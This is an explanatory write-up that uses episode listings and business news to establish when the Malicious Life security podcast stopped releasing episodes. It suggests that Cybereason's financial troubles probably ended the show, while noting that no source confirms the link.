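The show's websites stopped being updated while new episodes were still coming out, so they are a poor guide to when it ended. As of August 2026, the Malicious Life episode list ended with number 257, "Weev, Part 1". Podurama's *Malicious Life podcast*, a directory page that follows the feed, lists "Weev, Part 2" on 10 December 2024. (The directory's numbers run seven higher than the site's, so its number 257 is a different episode, from September.) Cybereason's *Podcasts* stops even earlier, with an episode from 15 October.

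The feed is better evidence, because podcast apps depend on it. On 17 July 2026, the German directory radio.de still listed "Weev, Part 2" as the newest of *Malicious Life*'s 265 episodes. At one episode a fortnight, Levi and Nelson would have made about forty more by then. Dark Reading's undated biography of Nelson, *Nathaniel "Nate" Nelson*, describes his work on the show in the past tense. Production has almost certainly stopped, though neither Levi nor Cybereason appears to have announced an end.

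Cybereason's troubles probably explain why Malicious Life ended, since a podcast is easy for a struggling company to cut. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, the company made three rounds of layoffs between 2022 and 2024 and announced a merger with a competitor, Trustwave, in November 2024, a month before the last episode. The merger failed. In March, Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank-Backed Cybereason CEO Quits After Boardroom Turmoil* (2025) reported that the chief executive had resigned after a months-long fight with investors and that the company was struggling to raise money.

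The timing fits, but no source connects the two events. Malicious Life had survived all three rounds of layoffs, and Levi or Nelson may have wanted to stop after seven years. The change of ownership cannot have ended the show, since LevelBlue (2025) completed its purchase of Cybereason on 25 November, almost a year after the last episode, but it may have made a revival less likely. Levi was still presenting Making History in 2026, so he had not given up podcasting, and the most plausible explanation remains that the sponsor could no longer afford the show.
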